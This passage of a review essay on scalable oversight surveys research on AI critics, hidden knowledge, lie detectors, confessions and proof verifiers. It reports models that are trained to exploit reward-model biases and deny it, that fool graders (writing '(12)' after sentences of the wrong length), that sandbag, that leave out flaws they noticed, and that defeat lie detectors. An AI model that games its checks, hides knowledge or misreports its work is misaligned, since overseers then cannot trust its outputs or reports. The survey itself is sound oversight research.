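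Leike was not entirely sure what Christiano meant, and his own description of the balance made the two sides more equal. He asked whether a smart agent could sneak malicious code past a motivated person helped by a "similarly smart" AI system. In this version the assistant still roughly matches the policy, and the safety margin comes from judging being easier.

Christiano preferred to keep the overseers' job manageable in a different way, by having them judge proposed actions before anyone carries them out. Judging the results would often be easier, but an AI system that earns reward for good results might seize control of the sensors or computers that report them. However, overseers who judge proposals may reject good ideas that they do not understand, as in his particle accelerator example. Christiano thought that the resulting loss was still small in most areas but could grow quickly as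 AI systems improved. He also saw a large loss as a warning sign that the model understood things about the world that its overseers did not.

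## Whether the assistant says what the model knows

An assistant that detects a flaw is of little use if it doesn't report it. Premise 4 of Leike's argument is that developers can train the assistant to report what it recognizes, in a form that people can check. Saunders and colleagues made the first measurement that bears directly on this premise. Their models are very weak by current standards, so their 2022 results are out of date, but the quantities they defined are still a good way to pose the question.

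### The 2022 experiment

The main task Saunders and colleagues studied was answering a question about a passage by summarizing one aspect of it, such as the tension in a short story. Contractors wrote more than 6,000 of these questions and summaries for over 2,000 passages, and the researchers used them to train a first model to answer. The contractors then criticized that model's answers. The researchers trained a second model to both answer and criticize, and the contractors judged its critiques. Saunders and colleagues used all of this data to fine-tune five pretrained models of different capability, each jointly on answering, judging and critiquing.

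They then tested whether critiques help people find flaws. Labelers reviewed summaries of longer passages, either alone or with up to eight critiques from the best model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. With critiques, they found about 50 percent more flaws in roughly the same time. They found at least one flaw in 54 percent of the model's own summaries when working alone and in 78 percent when they had critiques.

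The labelers might have accepted whatever the model suggested. To test this, some contractors wrote misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot, and recorded what the flaw was. Labelers found the planted flaw 27 percent of the time alone and 45 percent of the time with help, so they still missed more than half of the flaws when they had help. The contractors who wrote the summaries considered 73 percent of the unassisted critiques valid and 71 percent of the assisted ones, so the suggestions did not make the labelers much more credulous.

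Larger models gave more convincing answers, but their ability to criticize those answers improved faster. This supported the hope that the critic would keep up with the policy, but it did not show how much the critic was leaving out.

### Three gaps

To find out, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities of one model on a common scale. G is the average quality of the answers it generates. To measure D, they had the model write N answers to the same question, let its own discriminator choose the best, and measured the quality of the chosen answers. To measure C, they had it write a critique of each of the N answers. A person judged whether each critique was valid and how severe the flaw was, and the answer with the least serious flaw won. The generator-discriminator-critique gaps are the differences:

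$$\text{GD}=D-G,\qquad \text{GC}=C-G,\qquad \text{CD}=D-C$$

The main results use N = 2, meaning the model writes two summaries and one is chosen. Suppose half of a model's summaries are flawless, so G is 50 percent. Both summaries are then flawless a quarter of the time, both are flawed a quarter of the time, and exactly one is flawless half the time. A discriminator that picks the flawless one in 80 percent of those mixed cases gives D = 25 + 40 = 65 percent. If critiques lead to the right choice in only 70 percent of them, C = 25 + 35 = 60 percent. The CD gap is then 5 percentage points, because the model can sometimes identify a bad summary without producing a critique that shows a person why it is bad.

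The discriminator did better than the critiques on summarization, by about the same margin for small and large models. It also did better on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. The critiques did better on six-digit addition and reading comprehension.

The reversal happened partly because, on these artificial tasks, a program checked each critique against the truth but did not check the discriminator's judgments. A critic that was unsure about a sum could guess that the fourth digit was wrong, and if it wasn't, the program discarded the critique and the answer was not penalized. Saunders and colleagues point out that a person in the loop provides the same benefit if they can verify critiques reliably.

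The gap on summarization may also overstate how much the model detected but left out of its critiques. A discriminator could mark a summary down because it recognizes the style of a labeler whose summaries tend to be poor, without detecting any particular flaw. Showing people only one critique per answer is also a harsh test. When they saw eight, C went up, although it still seemed to fall short of D.

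There is also reason to suspect the opposite error. The discriminator learned from labelers' judgments, so D measures how well the model predicts whether a labeler would find fault. If the labelers all missed some kind of flaw, neither the discriminator nor the critic was trained to report it, and the gap would not reflect it. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective standard for summaries. They also trained their models only by imitation, without reinforcement learning, so the critic was unlikely to write anything that no labeler would have written. The task was also easy enough for people to do in about ten minutes, which left little room for assistance to help.

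### Two explanations

Leike, one of the co-authors, was encouraged. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, he calls the gap between discriminator and critic "surprisingly small" and says that his team had since struggled to demonstrate it cleanly, either on toy tasks or on programs they had made for the purpose. He asked why the gap was so hard to show if models had a lot of knowledge that they weren't expressing. But he found it worrying that the gap did not shrink as models grew, which would mean that a better base model was not enough to close it.

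The other explanation is that some knowledge is hard to put into words. Saunders and colleagues give the example that people can instantly tell cats from dogs but may be unable to explain why a particular photo shows a cat and not a dog. A model might likewise recognize a bad plan without being able to explain what is wrong with it, so its verdict could be right nearly every time and still give a person no reasoning to check. Saunders and colleagues warn that the gap could stay large for this reason even after much effort, and connect it to the problem of latent knowledge that Christiano and colleagues had described the year before.

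If Leike was right, training critics more should close most of the gap. If the model cannot put what it knows into words, more training may instead produce critics that make up plausible reasons for a correct verdict. The 2022 data could not distinguish these possibilities because the critics had been only lightly trained.

### What current models leave out

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can also check that reasoning for flaws the models noticed but didn't report. *MMPCBench* (2026) tested five such models on flawed inputs that combined text and images. On average, the models' final answers omitted 46 percent of the flaws they had pointed out in their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 omitted 28 percent and GLM-4.6V omitted 63 percent. The models were about equally good at detecting flaws while reasoning, but differed much more in how many of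 those flaws they reported in their answers.

*RPCBench* (2026) did something similar with requests for recommendations that rested on a faulty premise. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses, the model identified the faulty premise while reasoning but did not mention it in the answer. The suppression rate ranged from 12 to 73 percent, depending on the type of error.

Both benchmarks test whether a model volunteers a criticism while doing something else. An assistant's job is to criticize, so it would probably leave out less. In these benchmarks, anyone who can read the model's reasoning can also find the criticisms it left out, but reasoning doesn't always reveal them. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that reached the right answer after researchers inserted mistakes into their reasoning, without ever mentioning the mistakes. The researchers found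 a direction in the models' activations that corresponded to this silent correction, and could control error detection by pushing the activations along it.

*DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models reply to people in a crisis, comes closer to the 2022 comparison. When researchers gave a model a criterion that its reply had failed, it could nearly always tell a reply that met the criterion from one that did not. But when they gave the model its own account of what had been missing, the rewritten reply met the criterion only 53 percent of the time. The models were much better at applying a standard someone else had stated than at working it out themselves, though some of the shortfall may come from poor rewriting rather than poor diagnosis.

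### Reading knowledge from inside the network

Researchers can also bypass the model's words and train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's activations. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to define hidden knowledge precisely. For each question they collected right and wrong answers and looked at every pair consisting of one right answer *a* and one wrong answer *ã*. If Ω is the set of pairs and S is some way of scoring answers, the model's knowledge according to S is the share of pairs that S ranks correctly:

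$$K=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbf{1}\big[S(a)>S(\tilde a)\big]$$

Two right answers and five wrong ones make ten pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and a score that ranks the right answer higher in eight of them gives K = 0.8. Gekhman and colleagues calculated K for an internal score from a probe and for external scores, such as the probability that the model produces an answer or that it calls the answer true when asked. A model has hidden knowledge if K is clearly higher for the internal score than for every external score.

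The study tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book. K was 40 percent higher on average with the probe. In 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones, though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. *Structured but Silent* (2026) lists several related findings, including that some models state a wrong answer while their activations contain signs of the error.

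The difference was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama, two models of similar size. That suggests the amount of hidden knowledge depends on how developers build and train a model, so they may be able to reduce it. But these were small models from 2024, and a probe is another kind of discriminator, so its outputs come without explanations.

Sometimes a model withholds knowledge because its developer trained it to. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied models that often give false or evasive answers on certain subjects but occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have the information. When the researchers asked such a model to classify its own answers as true or false, it did almost as well as an uncensored model. They got more truthful answers by removing the usual chat format, by showing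 the model examples of truthful answers, and by fine-tuning it to be honest about unrelated subjects. None of these methods eliminated all the false answers.

### Training models to report on themselves

Fine-tuning for honesty can be very simple. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a model is asked for the term for cell death due to injury or disease. It learns to confirm that it told the truth if the recorded answer is "necrosis," and to admit that it did not if the answer is "apoptosis," which is wrong. Dietz, Wale and colleagues note in *Split Personality Training* (2026) that this training also made models more willing to admit to hidden objectives, which the factual questions did not cover.

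OpenAI has tried a version based on reinforcement learning. After a model answers, it writes a confession about whether the answer followed its instructions. A separate reward depends only on the confession's honesty, and admitting a fault does not reduce the reward for the answer. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is then usually the easiest way to score well on the confession. For example, a model with a 10 percent chance of solving a programming problem and a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader will score better by cheating. Even if a false confession would also fool the confession grader half the time, the model does better by confessing honestly as long as that grader accepts honest confessions more than half the time. It probably will, because the model can point to exactly how it cheated.

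One experiment deliberately used a grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words, and the grader got worse at noticing failures. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, but their accuracy rose to close to 100 percent. A grader too weak to find a flaw could still verify it once the model had pointed it out, as supporters of critiques had hoped.

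Barak and colleagues found that confessions fail more often when the model was confused than when it broke a rule on purpose. This fits the weak version of the capability-match claim, which covers only flaws the policy knows about. They add that a model might honestly answer every question people ask and still not reveal a problem nobody thought to ask about.

The confessing model has the policy's weights and can attend to the activations from when it wrote the answer, much as in Christiano's two-head design. Barak and colleagues had not yet tested how much this access helps.

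Dietz and colleagues have some evidence that the assistant says what the model knows. They add a small set of weights to a model and switch them on only after the model has answered, so that a second, "honest" persona can review the answer but not influence it. They tried this on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in a reward model and to deny doing so. One such bias favored answers that mention a country's population in parentheses. The table shows how often each reviewer flagged answers that exploited a bias and answers that did not.

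| Reviewer | Biased answers flagged | Clean answers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same model, without the extra weights | 0% | 0% |
| The original Llama 3.3, reviewing from outside | 46.1% | 1.7% |
| The same model, with the extra weights | 96.6% | 4.7% |

The outside reviewer, an assistant with the policy's base model but none of its later training, missed more than half of the biased answers. It could not have learned about these biases in pretraining, because they were invented afterwards. The comparison is not quite fair, because nobody had trained the outside reviewer to review. But the honest persona often named the specific invented bias behind an answer, which the outside reviewer could not have done. In many cases the persona described the trick accurately but still passed the answer, arguing that the trick was legitimate. Its written critique was then better than its verdict,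 the opposite of what Saunders and colleagues found for summaries.

Dietz and colleagues tried to keep the persona from merely learning to imitate an outside reviewer, which would have been a case of Christiano's human simulator. They created training examples by giving a model the same task twice, once with an instruction that encouraged misbehavior, such as not to upset the author of a bad essay. The AI system that wrote the sample reviews saw both instructions and both answers, so the reviews contained information that nobody could get from one answer alone.

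The method was bad at detecting made-up statistics unless the training specifically covered them. Dietz and colleagues suspect that a model can invent a number without representing it as false, which would leave an honest persona with nothing to report.

### How far to trust the reports

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested whether models admit to lying when simply asked. They put models in situations that encourage lies, such as speaking for a company that is recalling a drug. They measured success by the chance that a model gives a higher lie score to a random lie than to a random truthful answer, so 50 percent is guessing. The largest Qwen3 model reached 98 to 99 percent. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored between 46 and 80 percent, depending on the type of lie and the wording of the question, and smaller models were close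 to guessing. Fine-tuning raised Gemma's score from 60 to 95 percent on the types of lies it had trained on, but the fine-tuned model scored only 70 to 75 percent on other types.

Models of all sizes did better when asked whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. This seems to contradict the result from Dietz and colleagues, where the outside reviewer did worse. The results may differ because a reader of these transcripts could usually see the pressure that led to the lie, while the invented biases in the study by Dietz and colleagues were stored in the policy's weights.

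Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that a model may have no access to the causes of its answers. In one of their tests, examples teach a model that a star marks the correct option. The model then picks a starred wrong option and gives a plausible explanation that never mentions the star. If the part of the computation that writes the explanation receives no information about the star's influence, the model is not hiding anything, and training it to be honest will not help.

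Concealment is harder to detect when a model has learned it in training. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors. They first told 31 models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie, and all four detectors worked better on the more capable models. They then trained 13 models to lie about hidden behavior. The accuracy of the three detectors that did not read the models' reasoning fell from 81–85 percent to 50–65 percent, where guessing would score 50 percent. The fourth, which did read the reasoning, still scored 82 percent, but it had a large advantage because Cooney and colleagues had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the hidden behavior.

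Models also make false confessions. The ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, from which Dietz and colleagues' test model comes, admitted to hidden goals and similar misconduct on 17 to 27 percent of yes-or-no questions. Their persona rarely flagged clean answers, which is reassuring, but the method needs testing on stronger models. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model that had learned from a harmless teacher gave a specific, sinister confession whose details depended mostly on the question. An assistant under pressure to find flaws could likewise invent them, so people still have to check its reports.

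By late 2026, it is no longer hard to show that models have knowledge they do not state. How much they leave out depends on the question, their training and the kind of flaw involved. Premise 4 holds up fairly well for misconduct that a capable model represents as misconduct and has not been trained to hide. It is much weaker for trained concealment and for errors that the model does not represent as errors. The effect of model size also looks better than it did to Leike in 2022, at least for prompted lies. But the lie-detection studies measure only whether a model can be caught lying, while a critic must also explain what is wrong with a piece of work.

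### Learning about a model from experiments

*Foundation Models for Oversight*, a 2026 proposal from Transluce, would rely much less on the policy's descriptions of itself. Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for examining AI systems, proposes training a separate oversight model on the results of a very large number of experiments on the policy. Each experiment is a short program that may prompt the policy, fine-tune it, or read and alter its activations, and that prints the results. The oversight model learns to predict some of the printed results from the program and the other results.

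One experiment is a program that tests for sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). It gives the policy a set of tasks with and without a label announcing a safety evaluation, and another model rates the answers. The program then prints whether the labeled answers were clearly worse, followed by a description of the tasks. To find out when the policy sandbags, someone can give the oversight model this program with the first result set to "true" and have it predict the description. They can then run the experiment on such tasks to check the prediction, which works even if the oversight model is dishonest.

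Transluce hopes to extract about 100,000 programs from published research and run each on about 10,000 inputs, which would give about a billion training examples. The oversight model would then rely on a detailed record of how the policy behaves instead of a shared base model. It could learn about habits that the policy picked up late in training or cannot describe.

It would also have its own weaknesses. People have to turn each question into an experiment, and many of the experiments depend on another AI system to judge the results. It is easier to design an experiment to test whether a policy sandbags than one to test whether a particular 100-page proof is sound. The training data describe one version of the policy, so they go out of date as the policy continues to learn. Transluce plans to start with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and to scale up only if they learn to predict a few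 individual types of experiment. The proposal does not yet include results.

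## Whether judging keeps up with producing

An assistant that reports everything it notices will still miss flaws that it cannot recognize. Premise 3 of Leike's argument is that recognizing a flaw takes no more ability than producing an output that contains it. Researchers can test this by having one model both produce work and judge it. Saunders and colleagues did so in 2022 with five models and a few tasks, and later studies cover many more models and tasks. For an assistant that has to oversee successive generations of policies, the most important question is whether producing or judging improves faster.

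### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model's results improve when its own judgments filter its answers. Let f be the model that writes the answers and J(f) their average quality. A judge g gives each answer a score û, and a rule w turns the scores into a selection, for instance by discarding every answer below some threshold. The generation-verification gap is the average quality of the selected answers minus the average quality of all of them:

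$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big)-J(f)$$

Using the same model for f and g measures how well the model judges itself. A gap of zero then means that selecting by the model's own scores brings no improvement.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question and 60 are right. When it judges its own answers, it keeps 54 of the right ones and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 74 answers it keeps, 73 percent are right, a gap of 13 percentage points over the original 60 percent. A later model gets 90 of 100 answers right and still keeps nine in ten of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. It keeps 81 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so 94 percent of what it keeps is right, and the gap is 4 points.

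The second model had less room to improve, so Song and colleagues also use a relative gap. For each question, they divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible, and then average over the questions:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(f,g)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{J_x\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big)-J_x(f)}{J_{\max}-J_x(f)}\right]$$

In the example, the relative gap rises from 32 to 42 percent while the absolute gap falls by two thirds. But both models accept the same share of right answers and the same share of wrong answers, so neither gap measures skill at judging alone.

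Song and colleagues tested base models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, sampling 128 answers per question from each. On mathematics problems, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute, provided the model reasoned before scoring. The absolute gap showed no such trend, and the smallest models gained almost nothing from judging themselves. This mildly supports premise 3. The relative gap can rise without better judgment, as in the example, but a stronger model's remaining errors are probably subtler, so catching the same share of them may take a better judge.

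When the researchers kept the judge the same and gave it answers from stronger models, the gap shrank, partly because stronger models make fewer errors for the judge to remove. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports separately how often the same judge, GPT-4o, rejected wrong answers and accepted right ones. As the models writing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers it rejected fell sharply, while the share of right answers it accepted rose only modestly. An assistant that isn't updated as the policy improves is therefore likely to miss a growing share of the policy's mistakes.

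A matched assistant can also stop helping the model improve. Song and colleagues trained models on their own filtered answers, then had the improved models answer and judge again. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models still made mistakes, but their own judgments no longer helped remove them. The answers also became less varied, perhaps because the models had discarded rare right answers and settled on common wrong ones.

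### Puzzles and facts

The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. Sudoku should favor the judge, because checking a completed grid is much easier than completing it. But when Song and colleagues tested four-by-four puzzles, only the largest models gained anything from filtering, which raised the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter model from 9 to 26 percent. Checking was probably still too hard for the smaller models, which had presumably seen plenty of checked mathematics in pretraining but few checked Sudoku grids.

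On trivia questions, even the 72-billion-parameter model gained less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues had expected this, since a model that never learned a fact has little to check an answer against. However, in *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found a clear advantage for judging. They fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, for example that the substance Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to confirm or reject a proposed answer before they could supply the answer themselves. With enough training, most became as good at supplying answers as at checking them. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to supply answers collapsed, while the ability to check them declined more slowly.

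The same pattern appeared in GPT 5.4. It was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown scores, it accepted 80 percent of the correct ones and rejected 88 percent of the incorrect ones.

The two studies probably disagree because they use different wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues mostly gave the models wrong answers that came from elsewhere. Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers, so the wrong ones were answers it already found plausible. An assistant built from the policy's base model is in the second situation, so its advantage at judging facts may be small.

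Davidson and colleagues also found a weakness specific to judging. Models trained on a new answer to an old question gave only the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Similarly, on the weekly American music charts, frontier models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. An assistant with this weakness could approve a claim in a report that the policy would no longer make.

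### Producing what one cannot judge

An editor who writes well can usually also tell whether someone else's article is coherent. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed that an AI model's skill at producing work does not imply a similar skill at understanding it, because training rewards models for reproducing expert work and only indirectly for understanding it. They predicted that if a person and a model are equally good at producing something, the person will understand it considerably better.

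"The Generative AI Paradox" compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human workers on 13 language datasets. Each had to write an answer in one version of the task and pick the right answer from a list in the other. On 10 of the datasets, at least one of the models did better than people at writing and worse at choosing. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of a news article when the alternatives were about something else, but only 19 percent of the time when they were subtly wrong. In another test, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one.

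The comparison undermines an intuition behind premise 3, drawn from experience with people, that anyone who can write a program can review one. But the models are obsolete, and the comparison does not show that they judged worse than they produced, since the two scores measure different things.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested whether a similar gap remains in newer models, up to GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. They took mathematics problems with sound solutions and spoiled the reasoning while keeping the right answer. In some solutions they shuffled the steps or removed an essential one. In others they deleted a premise from the problem or replaced the argument with a circular one. The nine models solved at least 94.7 percent of the original problems. When they graded the spoiled solutions, the share they marked as flawed was much lower:

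| Grader | Solved the problems | Found fault with spoiled solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT o1 | at least 94.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT 5 | at least 94.7% | 51.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 (best of the nine) | at least 94.7% | 83.4% |
| 195 human participants, easier problems only | 80.8% | 74.5% |

In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The spoiled solution invokes a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts there must be 20 trucks. GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting the student with an equation the student had not written.

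The models' written reasoning suggests a cause. They often solved the problem themselves and checked whether the answers matched. To test whether the right answer was misleading them, the researchers took spoiled solutions that had fooled four open-weight models and changed only the final number, by one. The models reversed their verdicts in 50 to 87 percent of cases, although the flawed reasoning was unchanged.

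The paradox is therefore weaker in 2026 than it was in 2023, at least on these problems. Models could already solve nearly all of them, and the best models have closed much of the gap between solving and judging. All nine models caught at least 97.4 percent of flawed solutions that had wrong answers. The remaining failures partly depend on what counts as a flaw. Every model was poor at detecting missing steps, but the human participants were close to guessing on these too, and a lenient teacher might accept a solution that omits an obvious step.

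How the models judge is a bigger concern for oversight than their scores. A model that judges by solving the problem again can reject wrong answers only to problems it can solve. Judging is then no easier than producing, so the assistant loses the margin it would need to oversee a more capable policy. Solving the problem again also doesn't help with a proof or a research plan, where the reasoning itself has to be judged.

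Solving first can still be a good way to compare final answers. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, studied models that had to pick the better of two responses. On questions the models could solve, they picked the wrong response 15 to 35 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Given the correct answer, they all picked the right response about 95 percent of the time. The models apparently got worse at solving problems when asked to judge, so the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write its own solution before its verdict, with half the reward for each. Its average accuracy on four tests of judging rose from 67.0 to 72.7 percent. Its error rate on problems it could solve also fell, by more than twice as much as when only the verdict was rewarded.

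### CriticGPT

CriticGPT, the OpenAI critic that Leike described in his 2024 talk, was an early attempt to train a judge instead of waiting for a better base model to provide one. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compares CriticGPT with a version of ChatGPT that started from the same GPT-4 checkpoint (a saved state of the model), so the comparison separates the effect of training a model to criticize from the effect of its base model.

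The contractors who planted bugs in ChatGPT's code described each one as if they had found it in a review, and tried to plant bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Knowing where the bug was made it much easier to tell a good critique from one that only sounded good. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and trained the critic against it with reinforcement learning. When running the critic, they also generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and used the reward model to help choose among them.

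In one example, a program is supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", so it checks whether the file's path begins with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that someone could get around the check by giving another folder a name that starts the same way.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per review. They wrote fewer comments than the critic and sometimes did not know the software libraries involved. For code with bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. McAleese and colleagues estimated that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need about 30 times as much pretraining computation to match the critic's detection of inserted bugs. Assistants built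 from the same base model can therefore differ greatly in how well they judge.

The critic also invented problems much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false claims, and the researchers did not know which balance was best for training a policy. Human reviewers who started from the critic's comments could delete the bad ones. Their reviews were about as thorough as the critic's and more thorough than those of people working alone. They contained fewer invented problems than the critic's reviews but more than unassisted ones. People therefore contributed mainly by filtering the critic's claims, as Saunders and colleagues had hoped.

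These results provide little evidence about whether a critic keeps up with its policy. People chose and inserted most of the bugs, and the code was short, with no multi-file programs. A flaw spread across many lines might also be hard to describe in a short comment. But the experiment did establish that training a model specifically to judge makes it much better at judging, and later work has used such training to keep a judge ahead of an improving policy.

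### Keeping a proof checker ahead

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the most explicit attempt to create a generation-verification gap, in a mathematics model from DeepSeek. Its developers had noticed that models trained only to reach correct final answers often wrote invalid proofs and accepted other invalid proofs, even ones with obvious errors. They believed such models had no gap to exploit for proofs in ordinary language.

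They collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample. A complete proof got 1, a proof with minor errors 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. They then trained a verifier to describe a proof's problems and predict the expert's score. If s is the expert's score and s′ the verifier's, the reward was

$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

provided the verifier followed the required format. This reward has a loophole. A verifier that correctly gives a proof 0 gets full reward even if the error it describes does not exist. The developers therefore had experts score the verifier's reports as well, and trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported errors were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented error could cost the verifier its whole reward. The average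 rating of its reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before.

The developers then trained a prover against the verifier. At first, a prover that had to write and assess a proof in one pass tended to rate the proof correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The developers fixed this by basing 76 percent of the prover's reward on the proof and 24 percent on the self-assessment. A prover that writes a worthless proof and scores it as worthless can earn 0.24, while one that gives the same proof full marks earns nothing. The best strategy is to find and repair the errors before finishing.

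As the prover improves, its remaining errors get harder for the verifier to find. Experts would need more and more time to label the new proofs, so the developers replaced them with repeated checking:

1. The verifier reviews each new proof many times, independently.
2. Whenever a review reports a problem, the meta-verifier assesses that review several times, and the review counts only if a majority of the assessments confirm it.
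3. If enough confirmed reviews agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score.
4. If no review finds a legitimate problem, the proof gets full marks. The developers discard the remaining cases or send them to experts.

The verifier then trains on these labels to learn to find in one review the errors that previously took many. If it has a 5 percent chance of noticing an error in one review, it has a 96 percent chance of noticing it at least once in 64 independent reviews. Like Saunders and colleagues, the developers assume that confirming a reported error is easier than finding one, but they use a model instead of a person to confirm it. These labels entirely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks they agreed well with experts' judgments.

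This takes a large amount of computation. For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and reviewed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 reviews before any revision. In each later round, it paired each of the 64 best proofs with 8 reviews to write 512 revised proofs. If each of those also gets 64 reviews, a single round takes 32,768 reviews. The search could run for up to 16 rounds but stopped early if a proof passed all 64 reviews. Experts confirmed that the model had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They also gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90.

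Shao and colleagues provide the best evidence that developers can keep a judge ahead of a policy built from the same model. In each round, they trained the verifier first and then started the prover from the verifier's weights. But the verifier stayed ahead only because they kept devoting resources to it, and repeated checking works only for errors that the verifier has some chance of detecting. When it has no chance of detecting an error, step 4 gives the flawed proof full marks, and this label trains the verifier to rate such proofs as sound.

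### Separate training signals

DeepSeek's prover was poor at assessing its own proofs until the developers rewarded it for doing so, and researchers have found the same with other models. According to *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training a model to solve problems does not improve its ability to check its own solutions to the same degree, even on the same task. However, models trained only to check solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained only to solve them, and one 7-billion-parameter model did so with about a quarter as much written reasoning.

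This asymmetry complicates a plan that relies on the assistant improving whenever the policy does. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers may make a policy much more capable but make a copy of it only slightly better at judging. The developer would then also have to keep training the copy to judge.

The timing of that training matters too. Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, trained a model over three rounds to reason and to criticize reasoning. They then had the critic from each round assess reasoning from all three. For the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, critique accuracy in percent was:

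| | Reasoning from round 1 | Reasoning from round 2 | Reasoning from round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critic from round 1 | 25.1 | 24.8 | 19.6 |
| Critic from round 2 | 31.5 | 26.2 | 19.3 |
| Critic from round 3 | 30.6 | 32.5 | 24.8 |

Critics did better against the previous round's reasoning, at around 32 percent, than against reasoning from their own round, where they stayed at about 25 percent throughout. A developer who tested each new critic only on old outputs would see progress that did not exist on current outputs, where it was needed. Bao and colleagues blame the training data, which came from the previous round's model, so each critic had learned to find mistakes that its own round's model no longer made in the same way.

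Their solution is to train both skills at once on the model's current outputs. The model solves a problem, writes a critique and then attempts several corrections. The critique's reward is the share of corrections that are right, minus a penalty if the critique contains made-up claims. On average across four mathematics tests, this method scored 5.4 points higher than the best alternative with one base model and 3.7 points higher with another.

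Rewarding critiques by their results can also go wrong. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, trained a critic to comment on another model's answers by rewarding it when the revised answers were right. The comments became more useful, but the critic did not become much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Under some versions of the reward it became too cautious and left mistakes alone. Under another it became too aggressive and led the other model to change correct answers. Xi and colleagues therefore first trained the critic only to say whether an answer was right, then added the reward for successful revisions while continuing to reward correct verdicts. On a set of competition problems, the resulting critic judged 82.8 percent of answers correctly, compared with 69.3 percent for the best rival method. The accuracy of the revised answers improved much less, from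 46.1 to 48.6 percent, so even an accurate verdict often did not lead to a correct revision.

People who use a critic to supervise a policy need accurate verdicts from it more than successful corrections. If the critic is rewarded only for helping the policy improve, training may improve its corrections without making its verdicts more accurate.

The October 2026 study *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* extends this point to a single network that both does the work and judges it. The policy, which has 4 billion parameters, hands each subtask to a copy of itself. It writes a rubric, a weighted list of success criteria, before the copy starts and scores the copy's work against it afterwards. The researchers compared several ways of rewarding the copies in a text game that requires coordination. The policy completed 51.9 percent of tasks when an outside judge marked each subtask as passed or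 failed, and 51.1 percent when its own rubrics replaced these marks, with no training in how to write them. With training in writing rubrics, it completed 60.3 percent.

The researchers ran several attempts at the same subtask, learned from an outside source which had succeeded, and rewarded rubrics that ranked the successes above the failures. They could not just reward rubrics when the whole task succeeded, because the same weights write the rubrics and do the work. The two could adapt to each other, so that scores rose while the work got no better. Rewarding rubrics only for giving attempts different scores made the policy worse in a second game, since such a rubric can separate two attempts that both failed.

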